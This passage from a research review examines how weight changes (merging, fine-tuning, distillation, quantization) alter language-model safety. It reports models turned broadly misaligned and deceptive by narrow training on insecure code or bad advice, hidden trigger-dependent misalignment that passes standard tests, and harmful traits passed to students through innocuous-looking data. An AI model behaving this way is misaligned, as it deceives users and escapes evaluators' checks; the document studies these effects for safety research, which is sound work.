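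Hu and colleagues also argue that a blend adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. But a blend can be more useful to an attacker than the base model, because it can follow instructions much better and answer more questions about hazardous topics. An attacker could achieve something similar by fine-tuning the base model, so the added risk may be small, but it can't be assumed to be zero. Hu and colleagues themselves advise thorough safety testing before anyone deploys a blend.

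### Restoring refusals with a safer relative

Merging can also repair a model whose refusals fine-tuning has weakened. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with two low-rank adapters for the same chat model. One has learned a task, such as school maths, and the other has learned safe replies to harmful prompts from at most 2,500 examples. For each layer, they compare the task adapter's weight change ΔW_task with its projection onto the weight difference V between the chat model and the base model:

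ρ = cos( ΔW_task, C·ΔW_task ), with C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

A low ρ means that the task has changed the layer in a direction that has little to do with alignment. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they blend the two adapters in that layer:

ΔW_merged = (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safe.

The other layers stay as they are. The best results came when λ, the safety-aligned model's share of each blended layer, was between 0.1 and 0.4. For Llama-2-7B, λ was 0.2 in 28 of the 64 adapter layers, so the safety-aligned model's share averaged about 9% across the whole adapter.

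The table gives the share of unsafe replies to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, for three models with maths as the task.

| Model | With safety adapter | With maths adapter | Blend | Maths accuracy, before and after blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4%, 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2%, 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 6.8% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1%, 72.9% |

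In Llama-3.1, giving the safety adapter a 20% share in fewer than half of the layers closed almost 90% of the gap between the parent models. Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings using these same tests, which may make the results look better than they would elsewhere. But the rate of unsafe replies also fell on a second set of harmful requests, from 14.7% to 6.3% in Llama-3.1.

The method depends on measuring the direction of each layer's change. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose which layers to blend by the size of the change, Llama-3.1's unsafe replies fell only to 17.4%, and its maths accuracy dropped to 42.1%. Learning a task can change a layer a lot without making it less safe, and blending that layer then damages what the model has learned.

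### A misaligned parent

The unsafe parent in SafeMERGE had lost some of its refusals by accident. A parent deliberately trained to comply could do more damage, depending on its refusal margins as well as its share of the blend. Suppose the refusal margin for some request is 4 in the safe parent and −4 in the unsafe one, and changes linearly with λ. Under greedy decoding, the blend keeps refusing until the unsafe parent's share passes 50%. If the unsafe parent's margin is −16 instead, the blend stops refusing once that share passes 20%.

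This would explain why a parent's share of the weights poorly predicts its influence. A 10% share of the base model removed most of Gemma's advantage on ToxiGen, while a small share of the safety adapter restored most of Llama-3.1's refusals. The two results come from different tests, but neither model's behaviour changed in proportion to its weights.

If harmful behaviour had its own task vector, one could remove it by subtraction. RESTA, an earlier method that Djuhera and colleagues tested for comparison, tries this. It trains a deliberately harmful model and subtracts a fraction of that model's task vector from the model in need of repair:

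θ_repaired = θ_task − 0.5·τ_harm.

One such harmful version of Llama-2 gave unsafe replies to 94% of the DirectHarm requests. Subtracting the harmful task vector from the maths version of Llama-2 lowered unsafe replies from 27.8% to 7.5%, as SafeMERGE did. In Qwen-2-7B, subtraction lowered them only from 25.3% to 18.8%, and maths accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The harmful task vector evidently overlaps with useful skills, which is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find separate directions for safety.

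The merging rule also affects safety. When Djuhera and colleagues merged Qwen-2-7B models by simple averaging, unsafe replies fell to 8.2%. The rate was 15.8% when they instead used TIES, a popular rule that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over their sign. A safety result for one blend is therefore weak evidence about another blend of the same parents.

### Equal loss for different reasons

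Two parents may pass the same tests while relying on different features of the input. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied how such differences affect the path between two models. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected.

Lubana and colleagues added a box to small photographs, and its position gave away the correct label. One image classifier, trained with the boxes, learned to use them, and another, trained without them, learned to use the picture. The researchers found curved paths of low loss between the two models, but the straight line between them passed through higher loss, even after the researchers matched up the models' neurons.

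They then fine-tuned box-reading models on 2,500 clean pictures. In one case, 60% of the original training pictures had contained a box. After fine-tuning, the model classified 75.7% of clean pictures correctly, but it still relied on the box when there was one, which a test on clean pictures could not reveal. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When the box's position matched one label but the picture showed something else, the model gave the box's label 83.4% of the time.

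In similar experiments, models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model stopped relying on the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models always rely on different features if a barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for symmetries such as the order of neurons.

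Song and Zheng's survey presents the converse as a finding, that a low barrier implies similar mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues don't claim this, and a simple model shows how it can fail. Suppose a filter gives each request the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if the request is harmful, x₂ is 1 if it resembles a well-known test prompt, and both are otherwise 0. It refuses if the score is above 0.5. In the test data, every harmful request resembles a test prompt and no harmless one does, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A filter with weights (1, 0) then gets everything right, as does one with weights (0, 1) and every blend in between. The barrier is zero. But when a harmful request arrives in unfamiliar wording, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and only the first filter refuses.

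Two models can therefore have a low barrier between them and still have different values, if values include the reasons for which a model refuses. A tester needs prompts on which the features differ to tell the two filters apart, such as harmful requests that look nothing like a test and harmless requests that look like one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also move towards a relative without anyone blending their weights. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In a typical experiment, a teacher told to love owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove everything but the numbers and train a student on them, and the student starts to name owls as its favourite animal. In their experiments, the trait transferred mainly when both models started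 from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. Suppose the teacher has taken one small step from the shared starting point, and a student still at the starting point takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step can't point against the teacher's, so to a first approximation the student gets no worse at what the teacher learned, and it usually gets slightly better.

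The reason is fairly simple. If the teacher's step is δ, its outputs on some input differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. Imitation that minimises the squared error moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The product of the two steps is

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides δ, so the argument fails. The theorem doesn't indicate how strong the effect is, and real students take many steps.

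The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the copies mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of their answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

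Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and this shift accidentally affects the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can best reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, so it also learns to love the animal. In their experiments, removing the shift from the teacher eliminated almost all of the transfer. The same preference has different accidental effects in a model with different weights, so a student with different weights learns little of the preference from the teacher's numbers.

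An experiment with random noise supports this account. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the transfer had depended on meaningful links between animals and numbers, the noise should have weakened it.

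Later experiments by Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers when tested without that prompt.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the models need a common origin. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model, that differ in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

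| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common origin greatly strengthens the transfer but isn't necessary. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of the weights, so the failure that Nief and colleagues saw doesn't always occur.

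Nearly all of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but misalignment can spread the same way. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, a 2026 conference paper, describes students that became misaligned after training on seemingly harmless data from a harmful teacher. A later version, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), reports that this happens even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it. Checking the text for harmful content would not reveal the problem, but examining the weights might. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the student's adapter, without access to the training data.

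## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it emergent misalignment, and published their study in *Nature* in January 2026. Emergent misalignment is harder to reconcile with the idea that nearby models share values than the loss of refusals is, because a model trained to answer harmful requests is doing what its training examples showed, while a misaligned model also behaves in ways that its examples didn't include.

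### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing an undisclosed security hole that the user had not asked for. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

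The team also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment in the original tests. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause, since the teaching dataset contained the same code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in the intentions a reply implies, which are bad when the model slips a flaw into a stranger's program but not when it supplies an example for a class.

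The 20% rate comes from the eight questions the team picked afterwards, not from the larger set fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The effect was strongest when they offered the model a wish or asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it almost disappeared when a user complained about their husband.

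| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 240 unfinished sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |

The model fine-tuned on insecure code would have passed an ordinary refusal test. Harmful fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals within a few steps, but training on insecure code left them nearly intact and made the model less honest instead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw no strong signal on the same refusal benchmark after misaligning a model with risky financial advice.

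### Which data and which models

Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger of broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset made the model more misaligned than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

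Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of refusal training.

Training open models on insecure code does not reliably misalign them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models this way, most with two random seeds, and called a model misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, were misaligned on both seeds. Three more models were misaligned on one seed. All 12 became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead.

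Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible (r = 0.67 for insecure code). They acknowledge that this correlation rests on 13 models, including GPT-4o, and depends on the few with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among eight models of up to 70 billion weights. Ministral-3-14B was the most affected, with an average Δ of 0.57, where Δ is how much worse a model became as a share of how much worse it could have become. Some of that may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ability tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with a Δ of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual architecture is the reason, because in 48 of its 64 layers the adapter did not change the part that combines information from different tokens. Both findings about size could be right if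 insecure code has a consistent effect only in very large models.

### Does misalignment appear suddenly?

The word "emergent" can suggest that misalignment appears abruptly during training, or that a small weight change affects many behaviours at once. These claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other, because a model could become misaligned abruptly on a single topic or gradually on every topic.

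Evidence for an abrupt change comes from Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who reproduced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter changes the layer's output by

α · (a·x) · b.

The row a determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and b is the only direction in which the adapter can shift the output. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

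Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. To detect a sudden turn, they compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

c_t = cos( v_{t−5} − v_t , v_{t+5} − v_t ).

c_t is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses completely. In the first round of risky training, c_t spiked at about step 200, but misalignment did not rise at the same time. The spike did not recur in the later rounds, where c_t rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

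This weakens the case for a general transition but doesn't refute the original finding. Rao and colleagues used one model and mostly one dataset, and they measured misalignment only every 25 steps, on eight questions. They also compared the spike from a rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from a rank-32 adapter. More closely matched measurements might give a different result.

Rao and colleagues also found that a sudden recovery can depend largely on answer length. At first, 40 safe examples made the misaligned model behave well again, and it stayed aligned through another round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the recovered model again. Wang and colleagues had also reported a fast recovery in GPT-4o, whose misalignment fell to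 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. It is unclear whether answer length contributed to those results.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much of the task a model has learned when misalignment begins. They saved a checkpoint about every five steps and found the last one at which the model was not significantly less aligned than a copy trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Its alignment score dropped sharply afterwards. Across the seven runs with misalignment, stopping at that checkpoint kept 93% of task performance on average, and between 75% and 100% in individual runs.

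Misalignment from insecure code therefore tends to appear late in training, and early stopping is an easy precaution. However, "safe" here means only that 720 sentence completions showed no significant difference, so milder harm could have begun earlier. Early stopping failed on medical advice, where misalignment appeared after 39% of the task on average and no run could avoid it while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless medical advice is already close to their test questions about harm and safety.

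A late drop in alignment may still be gradual. When checkpoints are five steps apart, a steep decline looks the same as a sudden one, and the usual misalignment rate adds a pass/fail threshold that can make a gradual change look sharper. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted alignment scores against training loss instead of time. In most of their runs, misalignment grew roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss, with some fluctuations, so the change looks more gradual than sudden.

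### Why one change affects many behaviours

Breadth has a simple description in terms of gradients. Let m_x be the logit margin by which a model prefers an aligned reply to some unrelated prompt x. One small training step, δ = −η∇L, changes this margin by about

∇m_x · δ = −η (∇m_x · ∇L).

Training on insecure code can therefore change many behaviours only if its gradient overlaps with the gradients of many unrelated margins. The competing explanations of emergent misalignment can be read as different accounts of why these gradients overlap.

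Wang and colleagues think the broad change in behaviour comes from personas, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate in pretraining. To look for them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared how active 2.1 million features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most, they selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

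The most powerful of these features was named the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Because the intervention worked in both directions, it is better evidence than a correlation that the feature helps cause misalignment.

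On this account, a model can get better at writing insecure code by acting more like a character who would write it. That lowers the training loss, but the character also gives cruel advice and wants power. Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a single number, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

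Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The persona feature is also relevant to whether misalignment begins suddenly, because the model began to change internally well before its misalignment score rose. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only at higher shares of bad examples. It had risen by the time the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

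### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They argue that it generalises from its training data in an ordinary way, with more effect on similar prompts than on dissimilar ones. To test this, they measured how far each prompt lies from the training data inside the original model:

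d(x) = 1 − cos( h(x), μ ),

where h(x) is the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average activity over the training prompts. They calculated this distance before any fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned the model, gave it 822 real user prompts that allow a harmful answer, and had a judge model score each reply for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, replies were more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Harm on a given kind of prompt is therefore partly predictable before training starts.

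The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual replies, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result, although the pattern appeared in many layers. In all the datasets except insecure code, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which by itself leaves more room for a harmful answer.

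Their second experiment changed the format of the training data but not its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into requests for computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into conversations about how to write a program. With the same content, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average in the code format than in the advice format. A persona account would have to explain why the same bad advice makes the model a worse character in prose than in code. Distance is a simpler explanation, since the test questions are also in prose.

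Li and colleagues also tested an earlier claim by Anna Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same misalignment direction. The claim held for datasets in similar formats. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medically misaligned model cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. A fix developed for one misaligned model can therefore worsen another model with the same parent.

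Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models they had only told to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts close to the training data. The instructed models showed almost no such pattern on average, but they varied widely. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, similar to its value after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

These results count against a single universal switch for harmful behaviour, but they don't rule out personas. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, which would explain both the steering results and the effect of distance. Wang and colleagues also describe several features, which different datasets activated in different combinations. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. The simplest reading is that models learn several harmful directions in pretraining, and the fine-tuning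 data determines which of them get stronger and on which prompts they affect behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found some independent evidence that similarity matters. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on a test prompt in much the same way as on the training prompts, and the shifts were more alike when the activity on the two had overlapped beforehand. The activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning also predicted about 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

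When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the average evilness score for a single question could vary by 50 points or more. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction they had fitted to the model's scores on other prompts predicted it better, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. A misalignment rate from eight fixed questions may therefore depend heavily on their exact wording.

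### Looking for a narrower solution

Broad misalignment might be an accident of a particular training run, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a run that learned the same task without it. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the training steps are at each stage. Some schedules shrink the steps smoothly, and others repeatedly enlarge them, which can move a model from one low-loss region to another. They tried 29 schedules, according to the paper's conference abstract, all for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

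They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. The largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 when measured on 24 questions. It shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions, so most of the original gap was noise. Overall, the runs that learned the training data best were the most misaligned.

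This seems to conflict with the early stopping result, where models learned most of the task without becoming misaligned. One possible reason is that the two studies measured learning differently. A model can already write insecure code almost every time while its training loss is still falling, because the loss also depends on how closely it matches the exact wording of the examples. Another possible reason is that financial advice, like medical advice, may be too similar to the test questions for a model to learn the task without also giving misaligned answers.

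The search also covered only one model and one dataset. A schedule changes the path the weights take but not the training objective, while a penalty on drift from the original model would change both. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than a narrow one. If so, ordinary training will tend to find the broad solution even where a narrow one exists.

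### Misalignment that needs a trigger

Developers can suppress emergent misalignment by diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, or using inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so training is less likely to change the model's general behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that all three methods suppress misalignment on the standard questions but can leave what they call conditional misalignment, which appears when a prompt resembles the training data.

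The clearest example is a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dilution also hid the effects of training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original dataset with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the resulting models with and without an instruction to write each answer as a Python string.

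| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, with coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The GPT-4o models at both mixtures would have passed a standard test. A company that used one of them as a coding assistant could get misaligned answers to more than a fifth of questions like these.

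Later training on good examples did more to reduce misalignment. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a previously misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when it received the coding instruction. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, and the misaligned answers came mostly on two of the eight questions.

Models trained with inoculation prompting can still give misaligned answers under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model was much better behaved without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful or "maximally truth-seeking". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They also trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with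 an instruction to do so. When given that instruction again, about 22% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

Even one of the original controls now appears to cause some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code for teaching purposes, it behaved well on the standard questions. But when the questions came with a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

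Most of these triggers make an unrelated question look more like a training prompt, which fits the idea that similarity to the training data matters. Truth-seeking instructions fit less well because they mean nearly the opposite of the training prompt, although both are short statements about what kind of assistant the model is.

Early stopping may have the same weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained version. Measured misalignment can also depend on the length of the test prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found substantially different misalignment rates with longer prompts, and attributes much of a disagreement over whether dilution works to the standard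 test's short prompts.

### Steep slopes and missing distances

These results are all consistent with behaviour that varies continuously with the weights. For a dense model with sampled replies, the true misalignment rate is a smooth function of θ, so an abrupt onset during training means that the slope was steep, the weights were moving fast, or both. However, the experiments show that a slope estimated on one set of prompts may not hold for another. A fine-tuned GPT-4o can have almost the same Risk as its parent on the standard questions, but a Risk more than 20 percentage points higher when a coding instruction is added to the same questions, so a test on the standard questions alone would miss the problem.

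Estimating the slope requires knowing how far the weights had moved when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues report how the adapter turned and how large its gradients were, and Schreiber and Goldstein report training steps and task progress, but these papers do not report the length or relative size of the weight change at onset. The estimate could vary widely with that length. If misalignment rose from 0% to 20% over a weight change of length 3.14, the length of the Alpaca run on Qwen2.5-7B, the average slope would be 0.06 per unit of length. Over 0.071, the length of the harmful run on the same model, it would be 2.8, or 44 times as steep.

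An experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein on GPT-4o comes closest to testing how the size of a weight change affects misalignment. They cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, which normally makes the weights move less. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while its misalignment fell by 76.5%. This suggests that a smaller weight change can be enough to learn the task without causing most of the broad misalignment. But GPT-4o's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much smaller the change was.

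With an open model, a researcher could blend the weights of the original and fine-tuned models at equal intervals and test each blend. This would show how steeply misalignment rises with distance from the original, regardless of how fast the weights moved during training. Repeating the tests with triggers would show whether conditional misalignment begins at a shorter distance than ordinary misalignment.

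Such an experiment would also need controls whose weight changes are as large as those of the misaligned models. Domingues and colleagues made a benign version of 12 of their 13 datasets, with the same prompts and training settings but good answers, and training on these caused almost no misalignment. However, Rao and colleagues found smaller gradients when they trained on safe answers than on risky ones, so the benign runs may have moved the weights less in the same number of steps. The difference in misalignment may therefore depend on the size of the weight change as well as its direction.

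## Rounding the weights: what quantization does to refusals

The weight change in quantization is easier to study than the one behind emergent misalignment, because anyone can compute it exactly and build a different change of the same size for comparison. It also matters in practice, because people who run a chat model on their own phone or laptop mostly use a 4-bit copy, often made by someone other than the developer.

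Ege Kaya found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that two weight changes of equal size can move refusals in opposite directions. Kaya was testing whether rounding acts like random noise, which leaves refusals intact inside the safety basin. One might expect it to, because rounding uses no harmful examples that could push a model towards compliance.

### Rounding six weights

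The simplest method divides each weight matrix into small groups and places 16 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each group. Take a group of six:

−0.030, −0.011, 0.004, 0.013, 0.022, 0.045.

The range is 0.075 and 16 levels have 15 gaps between them, so each step is 0.005. Every weight moves to the nearest level:

−0.030, −0.010, 0.005, 0.015, 0.020, 0.045.

The file stores a 4-bit code for each weight (here 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 and 15), plus the lowest level and the step size for the group. Real groups often have 64 weights, so if the two extra numbers take 16 bits each, the total is 4.5 bits per weight.

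The rounding error is

E = dequant(Q(W)) − W,

where Q turns the weights into codes and dequant turns the codes back into numbers. In the example, E is (0, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, −0.002, 0), a perturbation with a relative size of 5%. In two models with about 3 billion weights, Kaya found a median relative size of 9% per matrix, nearly twice the 5% that *RAFT* reports for ordinary fine-tuning. With 8 bits there are 255 steps instead of 15, so the errors are about 17 times smaller. Rounding can also erase small updates, because nearby values often land on the same level, and this can bring back facts that a developer had trained a model to forget.

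The size of the error depends on how the weights are grouped and rounded, as well as on the number of bits. If the group also contained a weight of 0.300, the step would grow to 0.022, and the weights 0.004, 0.013 and 0.022 would all become 0.014. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured the effect of grouping in a small model that chooses answers from a list. Rounding to 4 bits changed 76% of the model's decisions when each matrix had a single scale, but 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own. Other methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values, so they produce different errors.

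### Shift and churn

To compare a model with its quantized copy, a tester gives both the same n prompts. Let a be the number of prompts on which only the original misbehaves, and b the number on which only the copy does. Then

shift = (b − a) / n and churn = (a + b) / n.

In one of Kaya's comparisons, n was 562, a was 33 and b was 68, so the shift was 6.2 percentage points and the churn was 18.0%. If the changes had split evenly, the churn would have been the same but the shift would have been zero.

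Quantization often changes many individual answers while barely changing the overall score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) called these changes "flips" and found that 12% to 30% of answers to maths word problems flipped under some quantization methods. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch than confident ones. This also happens in reward models, which score replies during post-training. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding changed 3.99% of one reward model's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points.

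Kaya used 8-bit builds to measure how much a seemingly harmless change alters a model's replies. Under greedy decoding, the same 16-bit weights always gave the same text. The 8-bit builds assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did, but reproduced only 7% to 35% of the originals' replies exactly. The judge model's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, respectively, and none differed significantly from zero.

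Churn roughly doubled at 4 bits, but ordinary sampling can cause as much. Two sampled runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization has affected a model's refusals, while a shift clearly larger than the 8-bit one is much better evidence.

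### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya tested the three models and their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Refusals depend heavily on the opening tokens, so any weakening of refusals should be easiest to detect in this setting. In the free start, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the first token. A judge model decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

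The table shows the 4-bit shift in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Model | Forced start, judge model | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

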